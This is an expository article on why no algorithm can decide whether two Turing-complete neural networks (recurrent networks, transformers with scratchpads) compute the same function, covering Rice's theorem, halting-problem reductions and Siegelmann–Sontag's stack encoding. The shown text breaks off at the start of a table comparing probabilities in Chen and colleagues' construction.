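# Undecidability of behavioural equivalence for Turing-complete neural networks

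## Behavioural equivalence, Turing machines and Rice's theorem

Two neural networks are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output on every input. Equivalence matters when engineers replace one network with another, for instance when they compress a large model into a smaller one, or retrain a model to withstand attacks and want the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the fixed pattern of operations that uses them) determine its output on every input, so it is natural to ask for an algorithm that takes the weights of any two networks and correctly decides, in finite time, whether they are equivalent.

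For some kinds of network, an algorithm can decide whether any two networks compute the same function. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives one for feed-forward networks, which turn one fixed-length vector into another, provided that their only nonlinear operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No such algorithm can exist for recurrent networks with unlimited numerical precision, or for transformers that can write unlimited intermediate text. These models can carry out any computation that a computer program can, and no algorithm can tell for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

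### What counts as the same behaviour

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos et al., 2022) defines two networks f and g as strictly equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every x in their common input domain. How strict this condition is depends on what f(x) stands for.

The output f(x) may stand for a model's final answer on input x. Some models run forever on certain inputs and never produce an answer, so the functions they compute are partial, meaning they have no value on those inputs. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) uses the standard convention that f(x) = g(x) holds if both sides have the same value or if both are undefined. Two models therefore compute the same partial function if and only if they run forever on exactly the same inputs and give equal answers on all others.

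A network can also classify strings by computing a score for the whole string and accepting it if the score reaches a threshold, say 1/2. Two such networks are equivalent in this sense if they accept the same strings, even if one gives every accepted string a score of 0.6 and the other gives 0.9.

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Equivalence between two models can require equal next-token probabilities on every text, or only the same most likely token. In an example from Eleftheriadis and colleagues, two classifiers with three possible classes output (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The probabilities differ, but the second class is the most likely in both. Equal probabilities always give the same top choice, so requiring equal probabilities is stricter.

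A looser requirement is agreement within a tolerance ε, where the distance between the two outputs stays below ε on every input. In the example no entry differs by more than 0.1, so the pair agrees on that input within a tolerance of 0.15. Close outputs can still have different top choices. For example, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) differ by at most 0.01 in each entry, but their largest entries are in different positions. Agreement within a tolerance is also not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, a network that always outputs 0.50 agrees with one that always outputs 0.58, which agrees with one that always outputs 0.66, yet the first and last differ by 0.16. Someone who compresses a model several times and checks each version only against the previous one can therefore end up with a model that no longer agrees with the original within the tolerance.

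All these versions quantify over every input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the requirement that two image classifiers give the same label to every possible image as very strong and highly unlikely to hold in practice. A more usable version covers only images that resemble those in a chosen finite set.

Behavioural equivalence is a different matter from having equal weights. One of Bollig's small networks computes the larger of two numbers as

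ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger. Doubling the weights into the first ReLU and halving the weight out of it leaves the function unchanged. Comparing weights can confirm equivalence, because equal weights in the same architecture guarantee equal behaviour, but it can never rule equivalence out.

Equivalent networks also need not share an internal mechanism. Exchanging x₁ and x₂ throughout the formula gives a network that starts from x₁ and adds the amount, if any, by which x₂ exceeds it. This network still returns the maximum on every input, but by a different calculation. The claim that part of a network implements a particular algorithm is therefore stronger than the claim that its outputs are correct.

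### Turing machines and the halting problem

To prove that no algorithm can do something, we need an exact definition of "algorithm". Finite automata are too weak to provide one. A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time from left to right. At each symbol it moves to a state that depends only on its current state and that symbol, and it accepts the input if it ends in a designated accepting state. Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of a's, but no finite automaton can check whether a string has as many a's as b's, because it would have to store the difference between the two counts, which can exceed any fixed number of states.

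A Turing machine adds a tape, divided into squares, on which it can write as well as read. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* the formal definition has a finite set of states Q, a starting state, a finite set of symbols Σ and a transition function

δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q.

In state q, with the symbol s under its head, the machine looks up δ(q, s), which gives the symbol to write in place of s, the direction in which to move one square, and the next state. The machine stops when it reaches a special halting state, and the tape then holds its output. The tape has no end, and there is no limit on how long the machine may run. Real computers have limited memory and time, so they can't solve any problem that no Turing machine can solve. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can,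 so "no algorithm" can be taken to mean "no Turing machine".

The halting problem is to determine, for any program p and input x, whether p eventually stops when run on x. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof that no procedure can do this. Suppose that a procedure H could. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses H to determine whether p would halt on its own text. If p would halt, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. The argument is called "diagonal" because, in a table showing whether each program (row) halts on each program's text (column), q reverses every entry on the diagonal and so cannot match any row, including its own.

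Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor the self-referential argument appears there. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm can tell whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the symbol-printing problem and the halting problem are easily translated into each other.

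A yes-or-no problem is decidable if one algorithm answers every instance correctly and always stops. Otherwise it is undecidable, like the halting problem. The halting problem is still semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" instance but may run forever on a "no" instance. The algorithm runs p on x and reports "yes" if p stops. (OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, calls such problems "Turing-acceptable".) If a problem and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the problem is decidable, because one can run the two algorithms side by side until one reports "yes".

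If two networks always halt and their outputs can be compared exactly, inequivalence is semi-decidable. An algorithm can try input strings in order of length until it finds a distinguishing input, one on which the outputs differ. If the networks are equivalent, this search never ends. Undecidability concerns the whole infinite family of instances, but someone may well find a proof that settles the question for a particular pair.

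### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is a single question about programs, but a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 covers almost every question about what programs compute. To state it, Dantsin and Wolpert number the Turing machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that every natural number describes one, and write φₙ for the partial function that machine n computes. They treat a property of machines as the set P of natural numbers that describe the machines with that property.

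- P is nontrivial if at least one machine has the property and at least one lacks it: P ≠ ∅ and P ≠ ℕ.
- P is extensional if it depends only on the function computed: whenever φₘ = φₙ, either both m and n belong to P or neither does.

Rice's theorem: every nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines is undecidable.

The property "computes the same function as this reference program" is extensional, because if two machines compute the same function, either both match the reference or neither does. It is also nontrivial, because the reference program has the property and a program that computes a different function lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this property, whichever reference program one picks.

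Rice's theorem does not apply to the property "halts within 100 steps on every input", because machines that compute the same function can differ in it. For example, adding 200 idle steps to a machine that always stops after three steps removes the property without changing the function. This property is decidable. A machine can inspect at most 100 squares in 100 steps, so it is enough to run it for 100 steps on each of the finitely many inputs of up to 100 symbols. Some other properties outside the theorem are undecidable. Whether a machine ever writes a given symbol, even one it later erases, depends on how the machine works, and Turing's printing result shows that this is undecidable.

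The theorem comes from Rice's doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, written under Paul Rosenbloom, and Rice presented it to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951. The published version, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), is about sets of numbers that an algorithm can list. Rice proved that no general method can tell from the listing program whether the set has a given nontrivial property, but added that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". In the same paper, Rice showed that the result for listed sets still holds when one considers only programs that halt on every input, so the difficulty is not due to programs that sometimes run forever.

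Rice's theorem holds for any system of describing programs that has an algorithm translating each description into an equivalent Turing machine and another translating each Turing machine back into an equivalent description. Dantsin and Wolpert use this general form to prove a version of the theorem for what they call RNN machines, which add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLU. Their machines also have unlimited registers and the counting and jump instructions of an ordinary abstract computer, and those instructions alone can compute anything a Turing machine can. For a plain network without these additions, a proof must show that the network's own operations are enough for Turing-completeness. A class of models is Turing-complete if it contains, for every Turing machine, a model that computes the same function.

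### How the networks process a sequence

A recurrent network reads its input one vector at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector of fixed length, from each step to the next. In Bollig's definition the new state is

hₜ = f(A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the current input, A and B are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A second layer computes an output from hₜ. When the network classifies a string, only the output after the last symbol counts; when it generates text, that output is a list of probabilities for the next token. The state always has the same number of entries, so any unlimited memory has to sit in the digits of those entries.

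A transformer consults the whole text so far instead of keeping a running state. It turns each token into a vector that also encodes the token's position, and passes these vectors through layers of attention and small feed-forward networks. An attention head computes a query q from the current position, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each position i that it may use. The softmax function turns the scores q·kᵢ into positive weights pᵢ that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average Σ pᵢvᵢ. (Theoretical work often replaces softmax with "hard" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score.) The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute probabilities for the next token. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats this until it produces an end marker. If it never produces one, the output is undefined. The tokens it writes before its answer form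 a scratchpad, or chain of thought, which can serve as memory because the model rereads them.

A state-space model carries a state along the sequence as a recurrent network does, but updates it linearly. In the definition that Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use, each layer computes

hₜ = gate(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ),

where gate(xₜ) is a matrix and inc(xₜ) a vector. A feed-forward network then turns hₜ and xₜ into the layer's output, which becomes the next layer's input. Nothing nonlinear ever acts on the state inside the recurrence. In time-invariant models the matrix is the same for all inputs. In diagonal models it may change with the input, but it only multiplies each entry of the state by a number of its own. The model accepts a string if its output after the last symbol is 1.

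### Complexity classes

Where equivalence is decidable, the next concern is how much time or memory it takes to decide. Complexity classes group decidable problems by how these requirements grow with the size n of the problem's description.

- P: an algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, for instance in n² steps.
- NP: every "yes" instance has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
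- coNP: every "no" instance has such a certificate.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- NEXPTIME: as NP, but the certificate and the time to check it may be exponential in a polynomial of n.
- EXPSPACE: an exponential amount of memory is enough.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE; PSPACE lies inside NEXPTIME, and NEXPTIME inside EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. In equivalence checking, an input on which two networks disagree is a natural certificate that they are not equivalent. For feed-forward ReLU networks, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether the outputs differ by at least ε on some input is NP-complete, so deciding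 whether they differ by less than ε on every input is coNP-complete.

How a problem's numbers are written affects its complexity class. A limit of one million tokens takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the limit takes linear time in the length of the unary description but exponential time in the length of the binary one, so Alsmann and Lange give separate results for the two notations. They do this for limits on input length and for limits on the number of bits.

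## From Turing-completeness to undecidable equivalence

An effective simulation is an algorithm that turns the description of any Turing machine into the weights of a network that computes the same function. If a class of networks has an effective simulation, no algorithm can decide behavioural equivalence for every pair of networks in the class. The proof uses no other fact about the networks, so it covers recurrent networks, transformers and any other architecture with a known effective simulation. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons below are between the networks' final answers.

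### Turning a halting question into an equivalence question

Choose a reference network R that answers on every input, and write r(w) for its answer on the string w. Let M be any Turing machine and x any input to it. From M and x, one can build a second network N:

1. Write a Turing machine T that runs M on x for as many steps as T's own input w has symbols.
2. If M has not halted by then, T computes r(w) and outputs it. If M has halted, T outputs something else, such as r(w) with an extra symbol at the end. (If the networks only accept or reject, T reverses the verdict.)
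3. Apply the effective simulation to T. The result is N.

The length of w limits how many steps of M are simulated. If M never halts on x, the simulation always reaches this limit first, so N copies R on every input and the two are equivalent. If M halts after t steps, N agrees with R on every string shorter than t symbols and disagrees on all the others. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, since we could build N, test whether it is equivalent to R, and reverse the answer. Building N takes finite time even if M runs forever, because it only requires writing M's instructions into T, not running M.

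The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves Rice's theorem with a simpler program that has no clock. The program runs a computation and starts to compute the target function only after that computation halts. If the computation runs forever, the program produces no output on any input. N always produces an output because it has a clock, so equivalence is undecidable even among networks that halt on every input.

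A small change extends the argument to references that run forever on some inputs. Computing r(w) may now never finish, so once M has halted, T outputs a fixed value c instead of a value different from r(w). This fails only if R also outputs c on every sufficiently long string. R cannot do that for two different values of c, so at least one of any two values works.

The reference network R can simply reject every string, for instance because all its output weights are zero. N accepts w exactly when M halts on x within as many steps as w has symbols, so N is equivalent to R exactly when M never halts on x. Even the emptiness problem, which asks whether a given network accepts no input, is therefore undecidable. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved undecidability for recurrent language models with a reference that always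 gives two tokens probability 1/2 each, and the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states the result as a theorem.

The construction also shows that testing all inputs up to a length computed from two networks' sizes cannot prove equivalence in general, even for networks that always answer. If M halts after a trillion steps, the shortest distinguishing input has a trillion symbols, although N's description need be only slightly longer than M's. If a computable formula could give, from the networks' sizes, a length within which any difference must appear, testing every string up to that length would decide equivalence, which is undecidable.

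### Why the simulation must be computable

Turing-completeness requires only that a suitable network exist for every Turing machine. The reduction needs an algorithm that finds it. Dantsin and Wolpert express the two translations that Rice's theorem needs in terms of numberings. Number the networks as well as the Turing machines, and write αₙ for the partial function that network n computes and, as before, φₙ for that of Turing machine n. The numbering α is acceptable if there are two computable functions f and g such that, for every n,

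αₙ = φ_f(n) and φₙ = α_g(n).

The function f translates networks into Turing machines. It exists whenever a computer can run the networks exactly, for example when all their weights are rational and they use only operations such as addition, multiplication and ReLU. With f, one can search for differences between two networks by running both. The function g, the effective simulation, translates Turing machines into networks, and the reduction relies on it. The general study of such numberings goes back to a 1958 paper by Hartley Rogers.

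Without g, equivalence can be decidable. *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems* (Moelius, 2012) discusses Friedberg numberings, which are programming systems that contain exactly one program for each partial computable function. Such a system is Turing-complete, and a computer can run its programs. Yet equivalence is trivial to decide, because two programs compute the same function only if they are the same program. The system has no computable translation from Turing machines, because with one we could decide whether two Turing machines are equivalent by translating both and checking whether the results are identical. Moelius also proves that if a programming system for all partial computable functions has decidable equivalence, its programs can be translated to and from those of some Friedberg numbering.

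The same can happen with programs that always halt. The primitive recursive functions are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Liu showed in *An Enumeration of the Primitive Recursive Functions without Repetition* that an algorithm can list each of these functions exactly once.

These systems are artificial, and the usual proofs that a neural architecture is Turing-complete do provide g, because they show how to calculate the weights from the machine's transition table. A single universal network is also enough if one can fix part of its input in advance. Suppose that a recurrent network reads a program p, then a string w, and then computes p's answer on w. Let h be its hidden state after reading p. An algorithm can calculate h by running the network on p with exact arithmetic, and a copy of the network that starts in state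 h computes the same function as p. Equivalence is therefore undecidable even for pairs of recurrent networks that have identical weight matrices and differ only in their initial state. For the same reason, if a transformer can run any program placed at the start of its text, it is undecidable whether two prompts make it behave identically on every text that follows.

### Rice's theorem for "RNN machines"

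Dantsin and Wolpert prove their version of Rice's theorem by showing that their RNN machines have an acceptable numbering. They obtain f by noting that an ordinary register machine can carry out the vector instructions. For g, they fix a computable one-to-one correspondence between natural numbers and finite sequences of rational vectors. Given a register program, the RNN machine converts its input vectors into a number, runs the program on it, and converts the result back into vectors.

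The register instructions perform all the computation in g, so the theorem would still hold if one deleted the vector instructions from the model or replaced them with any other computable operations. The proof is correct, but it leaves open whether a plain recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine. The model is closer to an ordinary program that calls a neural network as a subroutine, and for such programs the surrounding code is enough to make equivalence undecidable.

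Their examples of extensional properties also apply outside their own model. One is robustness, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Another, for networks with finitely many possible outputs, is that the groups of inputs receiving the same output are compact and well separated by some chosen measure. Both properties depend only on the function the network computes. For any class of networks with an acceptable numbering, Rice's theorem makes such properties undecidable whenever some networks in the class have them and others do not.

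### Degrees of undecidability

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. Logicians classify them in the arithmetical hierarchy, according to the quantifiers needed to state them. In the following list, C is a condition that an algorithm can check.

- Σ⁰₁: "there is a y such that C(n, y)". These are the semi-decidable problems, since an algorithm can search for y.
- Π⁰₁: "for every y, C(n, y)". These are the co-semi-decidable problems. An algorithm can confirm every "no" instance by finding a y for which C fails.
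- Π⁰₂: "for every y there is a z such that C(n, y, z)".

A problem is complete for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and an algorithm can translate every other problem in the class into it.

Two networks that always produce an answer are equivalent if, for every string w, their answers on w are the same, which is a Π⁰₁ condition. Deciding equivalence for such networks is also Π⁰₁-complete, because the clock construction translates each instance of "program n does not halt on input n" into an equivalence question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives that problem as Π⁰₁-complete. The same classification holds for next-token probabilities if the network computes them by applying softmax to rational scores. Two lists of scores give the same probabilities exactly when one list is the other plus a constant, so an algorithm can compare them without rounding.

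It follows that no algorithm can confirm every case of equivalence. If one could, equivalence would be decidable, because a search for a distinguishing input already confirms every case of inequivalence. The same limit applies to any formal proof system that never proves a falsehood and whose proofs a computer can check. If every equivalent pair had a proof of equivalence in the system, an algorithm could confirm every case by searching through all the proofs. Some equivalent pairs therefore have no such proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because a finite number could be added as axioms, and the extended system would then prove every case.

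Equivalence becomes harder if the networks may run forever. Two networks A and B are then equivalent if, for every string w and every number of steps s, whenever A answers within s steps on w, B gives the same answer within some number of steps, and vice versa. This condition has the form "for every … there is …", so the problem is in Π⁰₂.

To show that equivalence is Π⁰₂-complete, we reduce from the question of whether a machine M halts on every input. That question is itself Π⁰₂-complete, because for any statement of the form "for every y there is a z such that C(n, y, z)", we can write a program that takes y as input and searches for a suitable z. The program halts on every input exactly when the statement is true. Now let N be a network that runs M on its input w and answers "yes" if M halts, and compare it with a reference that immediately answers "yes" to everything. The two are equivalent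 exactly when M halts on every input, so a trivial reference is again sufficient.

For such networks, neither equivalence nor inequivalence is semi-decidable. Two networks may differ only in that one answers "yes" on some input while the other runs forever, and no finite amount of waiting confirms that a computation will never end. Even with an oracle for the halting problem, equivalence would remain undecidable, because a search would find any difference that exists but could not confirm every agreement. The same is true, without an oracle, of networks that always answer. A similar obstacle arises for programs that output infinite sequences. Endrullis, Hendriks and colleagues (2014) found that equality of sequences defined by equations is Π⁰₂-hard under every interpretation they considered, so no complete proof system exists for either equality or inequality.

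The difficulty of the equivalence problem depends on the reference network as well as on the networks compared with it. Whether a network is equivalent to one that never produces an output is only a Π⁰₁ problem, since a single output on any input is enough to show a difference.

### Why finite observation is not enough

An algorithm for checking equivalence can inspect the networks' weights as well as run the networks. However, inspecting the weights gives no advantage over a finite number of test runs for confirming properties of partial functions in general.

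In 1953, Rice described a general way to construct semi-decidable properties of programs that list numbers. The method uses a collection of finite "key sets" that an algorithm can generate. It runs all the programs side by side and accepts a program once that program has listed every number in some key set. Rice conjectured that every semi-decidable property that depends only on the listed set arises in this way. The conjecture is true, and the corresponding result for functions is the Rice–Shapiro theorem. A finite part of a partial computable function u is a function that agrees with u on finitely many inputs and is undefined elsewhere. By this theorem, a semi-decidable property of partial computable functions holds for u if and only if it holds for some finite part of u.

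Both directions follow from the halting problem.

- Suppose that u has the property but none of its finite parts does. Given M and x, write a program that on input w computes u(w) if M has not halted on x within as many steps as w has symbols, and otherwise runs forever. If M never halts, the program computes u and has the property. If M halts, it computes only a finite part of u and lacks the property.
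- Suppose that some finite part of u has the property but u itself does not. Write a program that immediately gives the answers in the finite part, and on every other input waits for M to halt on x before computing u. If M never halts, the program computes the finite part and has the property. If M halts, it computes u and lacks the property.

In either case, an algorithm that could confirm the property would also confirm that M never halts on x. No algorithm can do that for every M and x, or the halting problem would be decidable.

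The theorem applies to equivalence with a reference that outputs "yes" on every input. If "is equivalent to the reference" were semi-decidable, some finite part of the reference's function would have the property. But a finite part is undefined on most inputs, so it is a different function. If "differs from the reference" were semi-decidable, the reference would have to differ from itself, because the function that is undefined everywhere differs from the reference and is a finite part of its function. So neither property is semi-decidable. This is another proof that equivalence and difference can both fail to be semi-decidable for the same reference.

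The Rice–Shapiro theorem does not hold unchanged for programs that are guaranteed to halt on every input. Differences between such programs are semi-decidable, and an algorithm can confirm some unusual properties from a program's text even though no finite set of the program's values would settle them. A related theorem, due to Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Tseitin, still applies to decidable properties. For every function u that an always-halting program computes, there is a number n such that the deciding algorithm gives the same answer for all such functions that agree with u on the first n inputs. Equivalence with a fixed always-halting program is therefore undecidable, because another always-halting program can agree with it on the first n inputs and differ on the next one.

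### Agreement within a tolerance

The clock construction also shows that no algorithm can decide whether two networks' outputs differ by less than some tolerance ε on every input, which is often all an engineer needs to know. T can be written to give any output after M halts. Let the reference give every string a score of 0, and let N give a score of 0 until the clock reaches M's halting time and 1 from then on. For any positive ε up to 1, the two networks' scores differ by less than ε on every input exactly when M never halts. Therefore no algorithm can even distinguish pairs that agree exactly on every input from pairs whose scores differ by 1 on all but finitely many inputs.

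A similar result holds for language models if one compares next-token probabilities. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, the reference network always gives the token "a" a probability of 1/2, while the constructed network gives it 1/(e + 1), about 0.27, at the step when M halts. Whether two networks agree within a given tolerance is therefore undecidable for any tolerance below 0.23. Multiplying the constructed network's output weights by a large constant brings the lower probability close to 0, which extends the result to any tolerance below 1/2.

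The probability of a whole string is the product of its next-token probabilities, including that of the end marker. With the same two networks and a machine that halts after 20 steps, every string's probability changes by less than one millionth, so a modest tolerance would hide the difference. Chen and colleagues give another construction with a larger gap. If M never halts, every string has a probability below 0.12; if M halts, some string has a probability of at least 0.25. If the reference is the network that this construction gives for a machine that never halts, it is undecidable whether another network's string probabilities match the reference's to within 0.13.

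That construction depends on networks that may never stop generating text. When M never halts, the probabilities of all finite strings add up to less than 0.15, and the remaining probability is that the network generates text forever. Chen and colleagues call a network consistent if the probabilities of its finite strings add up to 1. They show that for a consistent network, an algorithm can decide whether any string has a probability above a given threshold. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of strings one by one until the total probability left for the other strings is below the threshold.

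The same method works for comparing two consistent networks within a tolerance ε. The algorithm lists strings until each network has assigned more than 1 − ε of its probability to the listed strings. Every remaining string then has a probability below ε in both networks, so its two probabilities differ by less than ε, and the algorithm only needs to check the finitely many listed strings. Comparing whole-string probabilities within a tolerance is therefore decidable for consistent networks. Exact equality remains undecidable for them, because both networks in the 1/2 proof are consistent.

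This algorithm works only for networks known to be consistent, and Chen and colleagues prove that consistency is itself undecidable. They also prove that no computable function of a consistent network's size bounds the length of its most probable string. When ε is small, the list must include strings of that length, so no computable function of the networks' sizes bounds the running time either.

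### What the theorem leaves open

Undecidability does not rule out a proof about a particular pair of networks, or an algorithm that always stops and is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown". Every such algorithm must answer "unknown" on infinitely many pairs, since otherwise one could add the missing answers as a finite table and obtain a complete decision procedure. There is also no best algorithm of this kind, because one can always add the correct answer for an "unknown" pair and get an algorithm that settles strictly more cases. How useful such an algorithm is depends on whether it settles the pairs that engineers meet in practice, which does not follow from the theorem.

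Dantsin and Wolpert point out that the general result does not rule out algorithms for restricted classes of networks, just as Rice's theorem has not prevented people from verifying particular software. The reduction applies only if the class contains the networks that the effective simulation produces. Those networks need memory that grows without limit, whether in the digits of a recurrent network's state or in the length of a transformer's scratchpad. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the negative results about recurrent networks led researchers to study networks whose hidden units have finite memory. Limiting memory also limits what the networks can compute.

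## Recurrent networks that simulate a Turing machine

To simulate a Turing machine, a recurrent network has to store the tape in the digits of its units' values. If every unit can only be 0 or 1, a network with N units has at most 2ᴺ states and can do no more than a finite automaton. Jordan Pollack described a network with continuous values that could simulate any Turing machine, but its units multiplied one another's values, and Pollack conjectured that this multiplication was necessary. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) refuted the conjecture with a universal network of fewer than 100,000 units, which combine values only through weighted sums. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced the number of units to 1,058, and Chen and colleagues give 886 for the 1995 journal version.

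These networks follow the recurrent update given earlier, with the saturated-linear function σ as the nonlinearity:

σ(x) = 0 if x < 0, σ(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and σ(x) = 1 if x > 1.

These networks have rational weights, and the type of weight determines which languages a network can recognise. *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993) showed that networks with integer weights recognise exactly the languages that finite automata recognise, while networks with rational weights recognise those that Turing machines can decide. With arbitrary real weights, they recognise every language, because the infinitely many digits of a weight can store answers that no algorithm could compute. Such a weight has no finite description that an equivalence checker could take as input, so the results below are about rational weights.

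### A stack stored as one number

A stack is a list that a program can read and change only at one end, the top. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the head, with the nearest on top, and the other holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right. To write a symbol and move the head one square to the right, the machine pops (removes) the top symbol of the right-hand stack and pushes the new symbol onto the left-hand one.

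Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack in a single unit. If the stack contains the bits a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, with a₁ on top, the unit's value is

q = (2a₁ + 1)/4 + (2a₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2aₖ + 1)/4ᵏ.

In base 4, each 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3. The empty stack has the value 0. Every stack operation is then a weighted sum, with σ applied where the result must be exactly 0 or 1:

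| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read the top bit | top(q) = σ(4q − 2) |
| Test for empty (0 if empty, 1 if not) | σ(4q) |
| Push the bit b | q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 |
| Pop | 4q − 2·top(q) − 1 |

The stack 1, 0, 1 has the base-4 digits 3, 1, 3, so q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the top, the network computes 4q − 2 = 23/16, which σ cuts to 1. Popping gives 55/16 − 2 − 1 = 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the remaining stack 0, 1. The next read gives 4 · 7/16 − 2 = −1/4, which σ raises to 0, the new top bit. Two more pops give 3/4 and then 0, and the test for empty returns 0.

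Because the digits are 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top has a value from 1/4 up to but not including 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. The gap between these ranges allows a continuous function to be exactly 0 on the first and exactly 1 on the second. Ordinary binary has no such gap. The stack 0, 1, 1, …, 1 would have a value just below 1/2, and the stack containing a single 1 would have the value 1/2. To read the top, the network would have to output 0 and 1 for values that can be arbitrarily close, which continuous units cannot do in a fixed number of steps. Binary would also give the empty stack and a stack of zeros the same value.

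One unit stores a stack of k bits as a fraction with denominator 4ᵏ, which takes 2k binary digits to write. The weights stay fixed during the computation, but the number of digits grows with the stack, so a network with a short description can still need unlimited precision when it runs.

### The rest of the machine

At some steps the network has to pop a stack and at others it has to leave it alone. The obvious formula multiplies the popped value by a control signal c that is 1 or 0, but these units cannot multiply two values together. Siegelmann and Sontag use the flat parts of σ instead:

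new q = σ( σ(4q − 2·top(q) − 4 + 3c) + σ(q − c) ).

When c = 1, the first inner term is the popped value and the second is σ(q − 1) = 0. When c = 0, the first term is 0 because its argument is negative, since q is below 1, and the second is q. For q = 55/64, the formula gives 7/16 when c = 1 and 55/64 when c = 0. This formula makes Pollack's multiplications unnecessary.

*On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2023) sorts the main hidden units into three groups: two units that hold the stacks, two that hold their top symbols, and one unit for each state of the simulated machine, exactly one of which is 1 at a time. The machine's next move depends on its state and on whether each of the two stacks is empty or has 0 or 1 on top, so a machine with |Q| states has 9|Q| possible situations. A single unit can detect one situation, because σ(s₁ + … + sₖ − (k − 1))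 equals 1 only if all k binary signals s₁, …, sₖ equal 1. That unit's outgoing weights set the next state and the stack operations. A program can copy all of these weights from the machine's transition table, so the simulation is effective in the sense that the general reduction needs.

To compute a function, the network first reads its input string in reverse, pushing each bit onto a stack so that the first bit ends up on top, and then runs the simulated machine. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) compares these two phases to the encoder and decoder of later translation models. One unit stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1, at which point another unit holds the encoded answer. The 1992 network takes four steps for each step of the simulated machine, while the 1995 version takes one.

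Siegelmann and Sontag applied their result to verification, concluding that no algorithm can decide whether a given unit ever takes the value 0, or whether a network running without input ever reaches a state and stays in it. They pointed out that the first question is decidable if the units are hard thresholds, since the network then has only finitely many states.

### Undecidable equivalence for recurrent language models

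The network just described keeps computing after reading its input, for as long as the simulated machine needs. Recurrent language models normally take one step per token and give the next-token probabilities immediately. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that a network allowed unlimited steps is more powerful than one limited to one step per token, so Siegelmann and Sontag's result does not directly cover ordinary language models.

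Chen and colleagues proved that equivalence is undecidable for ordinary recurrent language models with a single recurrent layer of ReLU units, rational weights and a softmax output. They call two such models equivalent if they give every string the same probability. Their proof turns a Turing machine M, started on an empty tape, into a language model in three steps.

1. They take a saturated-linear network that simulates M in real time and has one special unit h. If M halts after T steps, h is 1 at step T and 0 at every other step. If M never halts, h is always 0. The only token is "a", so the input contains no information apart from its length, and each further "a" gives M time for one more step.
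2. They replace each saturated-linear unit with two ReLU units, using the identity σ(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). For v = 1.7, for example, the right-hand side is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. Both new units receive the same weighted sum, but the constant added for one of them is lower by 1. Wherever the old network used the unit's value with weight u, the new network uses the weights u and −u. The difference between the two units then equals the old value at every step, and the network still has a single layer.
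3. They give "a" a score of 0 and the end marker a score of h. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of eʰ/(eʰ + 1) for the end marker. This is 1/2 while h = 0 and rises to e/(e + 1), about 0.73, at the step when h = 1.

In the reference model, all scores are 0, so both tokens always have probability 1/2. The string aⁿ (n a's) therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If M never halts, the constructed model gives the same probabilities. If M halts after T steps, it gives the following probabilities.

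| String | Reference model | Constructed model |
|---|---|---|
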